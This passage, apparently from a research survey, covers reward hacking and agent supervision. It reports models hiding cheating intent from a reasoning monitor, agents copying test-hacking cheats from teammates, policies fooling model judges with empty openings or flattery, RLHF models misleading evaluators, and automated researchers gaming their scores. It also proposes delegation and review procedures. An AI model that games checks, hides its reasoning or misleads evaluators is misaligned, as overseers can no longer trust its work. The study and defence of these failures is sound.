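This was a small run, separate from any production model, and Google analyzed it afterward instead of planning it as an experiment. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had seen the same effect in a deliberate experiment. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor did not flag, it eventually learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

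Hidden cheating can also arise without a penalty on particular statements. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studied open models trained with a commonly used penalty for moving too far from the original model. The models learned to hack the tests while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

### Cheating that agents copy from each other

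An accepted cheat can influence other agents even if nobody trains them on it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get past that test, but an agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

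Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without a planted example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

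Rejecting a cheat afterward helped only partly. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated. They may have learned a working method from the record as well as inferring that it was allowed. Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and two after a second.

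The effect varied widely with the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid used released models with fixed weights, so none of these agents changed through training. They copied what they saw in their context. When new agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. But if a developer trains its next model on work that a check has accepted, that model is trained to imitate any cheats in the work.

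Cheating also spread among agents in a mathematical project at Google DeepMind. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

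### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Developers can use a model judge to train agents on work that no program can judge. The model scores each attempt against a rubric, and a program combines the scores into a single reward. The program can average the scores or, as Tian and colleagues propose, give the reward only if the attempt meets every criterion, though they acknowledge that this makes rewards very rare. An agent that meets each of ten criteria half of the time, independently, meets all ten in about one attempt in 1,000, so a group of eight attempts will almost always earn no reward. Averaging lets the agent learn from partial success, so a company could train on the average and still accept only work that meets every criterion.

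In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. The best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with training on a judge's overall score without a rubric. HealthBench also uses a model judge with rubrics, so part of the larger gain may come from learning what such judges score highly. GPQA Diamond questions have fixed answers, so the smaller gain is better evidence that the model's knowledge improved.

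Programs and judges may also work better together. In the WorkForge experiment, the model trained on trajectories selected by both did best.

Training also tests a judge far more severely than ordinary use does. The Universal Verifier passed 8% of failed attempts by agents that had not trained against it. If an agent finds a kind of bad answer that the judge always accepts, training makes that kind more common, as it did with the fraud warning, and the false-pass rate rises.

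*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings, such as a promise to work step by step, and the judge marked these as correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler case, in which the model began to flatter the user and praise its own answers.

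Researchers have tested several defenses.

Two methods help a judge reject tricks, but only tricks that somebody has already noticed. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labeled as wrong answers, to their judge's training data, and the new judge almost never accepted such answers. Huang and colleagues added a criterion against flattery and self-praise.

**Changing the rubric during training.** In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare new answers from the model being trained with those of an earlier version, and write criteria for the differences that mattered. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric, but model judges also scored several of the benchmarks.

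**Holding back a separate check.** Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large model in place of human judgment and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained a language model to please a smaller judge. Let *d* measure how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The smaller judge's score kept rising, but the large model's score followed

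*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the judge. This rises at first, peaks when ln *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, and then falls. A developer who regularly measures quality with a check that plays no part in the reward can stop near the peak. If the developer uses that check to choose among many training runs, though, it gradually becomes part of what the training optimizes.

**Collecting fresh human ratings.** In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their judge about once a week with people's ratings of the latest model's answers. Crowd workers preferred a model trained partly on fresh ratings to one trained on the same amount of older data. People rating new answers can catch a trick that earlier ratings missed, as long as they can recognize it.

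### Learning to look successful

Some researchers worry that agents will learn a more general habit of doing good work where someone can check it and only appearing to do so elsewhere. The best direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on reading questions and programming problems, rewarding them for approval from humans or from a judge that imitated human approval. The researchers knew the right answers, but the evaluators did not and had only a few minutes to judge each answer.

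After training, the models convinced evaluators more often without being right more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models learned to select supporting evidence, argue consistently for a wrong answer, and write code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, but many companies don't have more time either.

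This experiment shows that models can become more persuasive on the kind of task they trained on. It is less clear whether the habit spreads to very different tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that had learned to hack coding tests also behaved worse on a range of unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models, which consistently learned to hack but misbehaved badly on only some of the other evaluations. Vaid's agents, too, cheated again on a new problem only some of the time.

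When a task has no check, nobody can directly measure how often an agent only looks successful. But a developer can imitate the situation, as Wen and colleagues did, by choosing tasks with known answers and hiding the answers from everyone who supplies the reward. If approval then rises during training and accuracy doesn't, the developer has reason to distrust the same reward on tasks whose answers nobody knows.

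## How should an agent be supervised when success cannot be established in time?

A company often has to act on an agent's work before anyone can know whether it is right. If an agent recommends dropping a supplier, the company can't wait two years to see how that turns out. But it can decide, for each part of the work, what the agent may do without asking.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list properties of a task that bear on this decision. They include how much harm a failure would do, how hard the result is to verify, how easily someone can reverse its effects, and how far success is a matter of preference. A company can turn these into a procedure with four steps:

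1. Split the assignment into parts that each have their own result.
2. For each part, name the strongest check that gives a verdict before the result takes effect, and write down what it misses.
3. Estimate what an undetected error would cost and whether anyone could undo it.
4. Decide whether the agent may do the part alone, may only propose a result, or shouldn't get the part at all.

For step 1, Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition". *DelegateEval* (2026) describes this as dividing a task until whoever delegates it has a suitable way to establish that each part is complete. Some parts will still depend on judgment, however finely the company divides the task.

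A rough calculation helps with step 4. Let *B* be what the company saves by giving a part to the agent. The agent is wrong with probability *q*, the check misses a share *m* of the errors, and each missed error costs *L*. A human review costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors that the check missed. The average gain is then

- *B* − *qmL* if the agent acts alone,
- *B* − *c* − *qm*(1 − *d*)*L* if the agent proposes and a person approves,
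- 0 if the company keeps the part to itself.

### The supplier review

Suppose the company that makes bicycle locks wants to reduce its steel suppliers from three to two. An agent has to reconcile 1,200 invoices with orders and delivery notes, move the suppliers' records to a new purchasing system, recommend which supplier to drop, and write to that supplier.

Having the agent write the letter saves $60 of a manager's time. Suppose 1% of such letters contain a serious error, such as the wrong end date, each error costs $50,000, and a program that compares the letter with the contract misses 10% of these errors. If the agent sends the letter itself, the company gains an average of 60 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 50,000 = $10. If the manager reads the draft, which costs $10 and catches 90% of the remaining errors, the average gain is 60 − 10 − 5 = $45. The agent should therefore write the letter, and the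 manager should read it before sending it.

Splitting the work also reveals that nobody had listed the task of changing suppliers' bank details. An email requesting such a change may come from a thief. Suppose the agent saves $20 per request, 1% of requests are fraudulent, the available check misses half of those, and each missed fraud costs $80,000. Acting alone, the agent loses the company an average of $380 per request. Adding a reviewer who reads the same email for $10 and catches half of the remaining frauds only reduces the loss to $190. The company should not give this task to the agent, and should have someone confirm each change by phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

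These inputs are guesses, but reading the letter is worth the cost whenever more than about one letter in 450 has a serious error. To show that the rate is lower, the company would need about 1,350 letters in a row without a serious error. A company that drops one supplier a year will never have that evidence, so it should keep reviewing rare and costly actions however good the agent seems. It should also limit the loss it will accept from any single error, because the average loss can be low even when one error would be disastrous.

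| Part | Strongest check in time | Cost of an undetected error | Can anyone undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices with orders and deliveries | A program recomputes every match and the totals | About $200 per invoice | Yes, until a payment leaves | Match alone, propose payments |
| Copy records to the new system | A program compares every field | Late orders | Yes, if the old system still exists | Copy alone, in batches |
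| Delete the old records | None for uses that nobody knows about | Lost history | Only from a backup | Propose, after three months |
| Change bank details | None, since a forged email can look right | $80,000 | Rarely | Nothing |
| Recommend which supplier to drop | A program traces each figure to a record | $300,000 if production stops | Partly, since the supplier may not come back | Propose, with the case against |
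| Write to the supplier | Names and dates match the contract | $50,000 | No | Draft |

The four tasks are now divided into six parts, and the recommendation is still the hardest to check. A program can confirm that one supplier delivered late 14 times, but no check can establish in time whether the company will be better off without that supplier.

### What "undo" requires

Drafts and delays work by allowing a check before the irreversible step. A one-hour delay before sending an email helps only if somebody reads it within that hour.

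The delay can also last until a fact is settled, rather than for a fixed time. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's refund until the agent's belief that the customer is eligible has been confirmed or dropped, but lets reversible steps proceed. The lock company could block the letter until the head of purchasing has recorded a decision. This prevents the agent from acting on a guess, though a confirmed belief can still be false.

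*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A letter to a supplier fails the last requirement as soon as it arrives, even if the agent can delete its own copy.

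Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he kept only about half, and nearly all of his changes moved a tool to a less reversible class. The ratings are compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, because agents may seldom use the least reversible tools.

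Restoring an earlier state can itself do damage. If the agent moves the supplier records on Monday, a colleague corrects a phone number on Tuesday, and the company restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, the correction is lost. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased a later writer's work in this way. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi also found that the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) in the version-control program Git failed to restore an unfinished merge. A company should therefore rehearse an undo before relying on it.

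It also has to notice the error in time. If someone does so with probability *u*, repair costs *r*, and an unrepaired error costs *F*, the average cost is

*L* = *ur* + (1 − *u*)*F*.

If an error costs $50 to repair when people notice it in time and $5,000 when they don't, the expected cost per error, *L*, is $545 if they notice 90% of errors in time and $2,525 if they notice half. Making repairs free would save at most $45 per error in these two cases.

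Payments and messages are the hardest actions to reverse, and few systems try to reverse them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability, especially when it means undoing external effects. It notes that popular benchmarks test whether an action was correct, but not whether the system could trace and undo a wrong one.

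### Trials, limits and a named owner

A small trial limits the damage from an error and may reveal it. The company could have the agent move 50 records, then 500, then the rest. If 1% of records cause a problem, a random 50 will include one or more of them only 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The company should deliberately include awkward cases, such as a foreign supplier, two suppliers with the same name, and a record without a tax number. A one-day trial won't reveal an error that appears only in a yearly report.

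Spending limits cap *L*. A limit of $500 per payment should be combined with a daily limit, because an agent could otherwise make 100 payments of $400 to the wrong account. Access limits prevent whole classes of error, but two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read one supplier's confidential prices and write to another supplier can leak those prices.

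Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this problem on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once the agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A simpler rule, which requires approval for every change, would have stopped 18 of those actions for approval, and the new rule would have stopped all 29. The new rule catches the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. Both rules therefore produce about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and people who get that many may stop reading them. Because the test used recorded runs, it can't show how anyone would have answered.

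Each proposal also needs a named person who owns the decision. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from dividing work, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility. That person must have time to read the proposal, enough knowledge to judge it and the power to refuse it. Aviation researchers have found that junior crew members may not voice concerns to a much more senior colleague, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to be similarly reluctant to challenge instructions. If the chief executive has already said which supplier she dislikes, neither the agent nor a junior buyer is well placed to contradict her.

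### Letting the agent report "not established"

An agent that can report only "done" or "failed" has to guess when it can't tell which is true. The company should also accept "not established", along with what the agent checked and what evidence would settle the question. For example, if the agent can't match 27 invoices because their delivery notes are missing, reporting that is more useful than supplying 27 plausible matches.

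In the HERA experiments, the instruction about abstaining also made the agent complete fewer of the possible tasks, so offering the option isn't enough. Luo and colleagues did better by repeatedly revising the software around the model in response to its failures. Among other changes, the revised software made the agent compare evidence from several sources and check interacting conditions together before acting. GPT-5.6-Luna then declined 83.3% of impossible tasks and completed 76.7% of possible ones, gains of about 22 and 8 percentage points. The same software raised the rate of correct refusals in 19 other models by an average of 15.3 percentage points, but roughly doubled the typical cost.

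The agent still failed to decline one impossible task in six. These tasks were also known to be impossible, whereas there may be nobody who knows whether an invoice without a delivery note is valid. The company can test its own agent by removing a necessary document from some old assignments and leaving others complete. If the agent reports "not established" on the complete assignments too, it is only avoiding work.

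### A record that goes with the work

Weyuker proposed five items of minimum documentation for programs without an oracle. They also suit agents' work.

| Item | Entry for the supplier review |
|---|---|
| How the testers chose the tests | Every invoice, plus 40 random supplier records and 20 awkward ones |
| How fully they carried out that plan | The program tested 1,173 of 1,200 invoices, and 27 had no delivery note |
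| The inputs | The manager's request, with saved copies of the invoices and contracts |
| The outputs | The mismatches, the moved records, the recommendation and every draft of the letter |
| How someone judged the results | A program compared totals to the cent, and the head of purchasing judged the recommendation. Nobody checked whether two suppliers could meet a sudden rise in orders |

The last entry matters most because it also covers what nobody checked. If the agent takes actions, the record also needs the owner's name and the information needed to reverse each action, such as a payment number or the location of a saved copy. *Always-On Agents* points out that a system can't trace and undo an action later unless it recorded this information when it acted.

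The testing plan should be written before anyone sees the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied this rule to AI agents doing research. Each agent had to describe its method, with reasons and settings, before training began. The system froze the description so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the score. A separate model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. The lock company could likewise freeze its criteria for a good supplier before the agent names one.

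### Outcomes that arrive late

Some work is finished when the agent delivers it, while other work stays open because later events can force someone to revisit it. Xu and colleagues call this difference work persistence. A company can keep an open entry in its records for each late outcome, with an owner and a review date.

How much a supervisor learns from checking the outcome later depends on the task. Forecasters can score a prediction of a hurricane's path within days by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. They issue a new track every six hours, so a single storm can produce dozens of scored forecasts. A company may never find out for certain whether it hired the right person, because it doesn't see how the rejected candidate would have done, and the manager who chose the new employee often also rates her work. The effect of a new policy is also hard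 to judge, because prices, competitors and staff change while it is in force.

The company can still ask the agent for forecasts that it can score. Along with its recommendation, the agent might give a 90% chance that the two remaining suppliers will deliver at least 95% of orders on time over the next 60 days. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the forecast probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. One forecast proves little, since an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten. Good scores over 50 forecasts would show that the agent understands deliveries, but not that it chose the right supplier to drop.

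Early indicators are measurements that become available before the outcome and should predict it, such as on-time deliveries in the first month. They can mislead. If the company holds six weeks of steel in stock, production will run smoothly for a month whichever supplier it drops. A good change may look bad at first because the remaining suppliers need time to hire staff. And an agent that knows the indicator may improve it while making the outcome worse, for example by ordering so early that no delivery can be late, which fills the warehouse.

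An indicator can also predict an outcome well until somebody tries to change the indicator. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died among those given one of two such drugs as among those given a placebo.

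The company can test an indicator on old decisions. If first-month deliveries didn't predict second-year costs in its last 20 supplier changes, they are a poor way to judge the current change. The company can also commit gradually, by halving a supplier's orders for three months before it ends the contract. Halving orders costs less to reverse than ending the contract, though a supplier that guesses the reason may raise its prices or give other customers priority.

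### When AI systems do safety research

The hardest case is using AI systems to research how to keep other, very capable AI systems under control. An error in this research could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system.

Optimists argue that research, like a sudoku, is easier to check than to produce. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), adds that human researchers must be able to recognize a solution if they could solve the problem by themselves. But he notes that when they check a colleague's work, they usually also have reason to believe the colleague is honestly trying to do it well. He compares this with a detective who believes an alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented such a detailed story, though a much more intelligent suspect could have.

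Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they only have to see whether a number improves. In what he calls normal science, they test ideas by experiment or check them with mathematics, and experts have often come to agree. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to persist. The classification depends on what evidence is available when somebody has to decide, so Carlsmith counts a prediction about the next 30 years as conceptual because its factual answer comes too late.

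Much safety research is empirical, including the OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to hide its intentions from a monitor. Judging whether many such experiments together show that a system is safe is partly conceptual. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve methods for checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

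One objection is that normal science and conceptual work are hard to separate. In the LessWrong discussion of *can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader argues that Carlsmith underestimates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals and found very different numbers, and someone has to work out what each one measures before using any of them. Still, a biologist who is unsure can run another experiment, which is usually not an option for a philosopher.

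*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a more serious objection, which applies even if no AI system sabotages the research. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a human wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. And agents can write more papers than anyone can review carefully.

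Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose the chance that a new system is safe starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and the remaining risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false, in which case they provide no evidence. The risk is then

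0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%,

or about 50 times as high. The institute's paper considers this a problem for debate and for methods that divide a question into parts, because none of them has a good way to combine correlated judgments.

### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Recent experiments support Carlsmith's optimism about work with a measurable result. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They measured success as

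(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with right answers − weak teacher's score).

A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the right answers. In seven days, two of the researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so an agent could learn the right answer by changing one answer and seeing whether its score rose. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than proposing them would have. This supports the claim that evaluation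 is easier, but only once people have a score they can trust, and the cheating shows that such a score is hard to get.

Chen and colleagues used stricter controls when they had agents correct ten known faults in small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The score multiplied results from several benchmarks, so an agent couldn't make up for a lack of progress on one by excelling on another. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For the seven faults on which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. However, the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and may have missed other cases.

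People chose the benchmarks in both experiments. Choosing and judging experiments is less mechanical, and models are less reliable at it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder design in both orders of presentation. Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Models often preferred a flawed design because it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, qualities that might persuade a human reviewer too.

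That score may understate the model's ability, because the researchers removed easy pairs and estimate that only 86% of the rest are valid. But reviewing real research may be harder than this test, because the reviewer sees a single design instead of a pair in which exactly one is known to have a planted flaw.

The procedure for the supplier review is a possible model for dividing this work. Agents can run experiments alone on isolated computers if a test they can't access determines the score. They can propose what the results mean and what to measure next, but a person should decide. Developers shouldn't let agents make the final judgment on whether a new system is safe to deploy. No check can settle that question in advance, and if the answer is wrong, it may be too late to undo the harm by the time anyone finds out.
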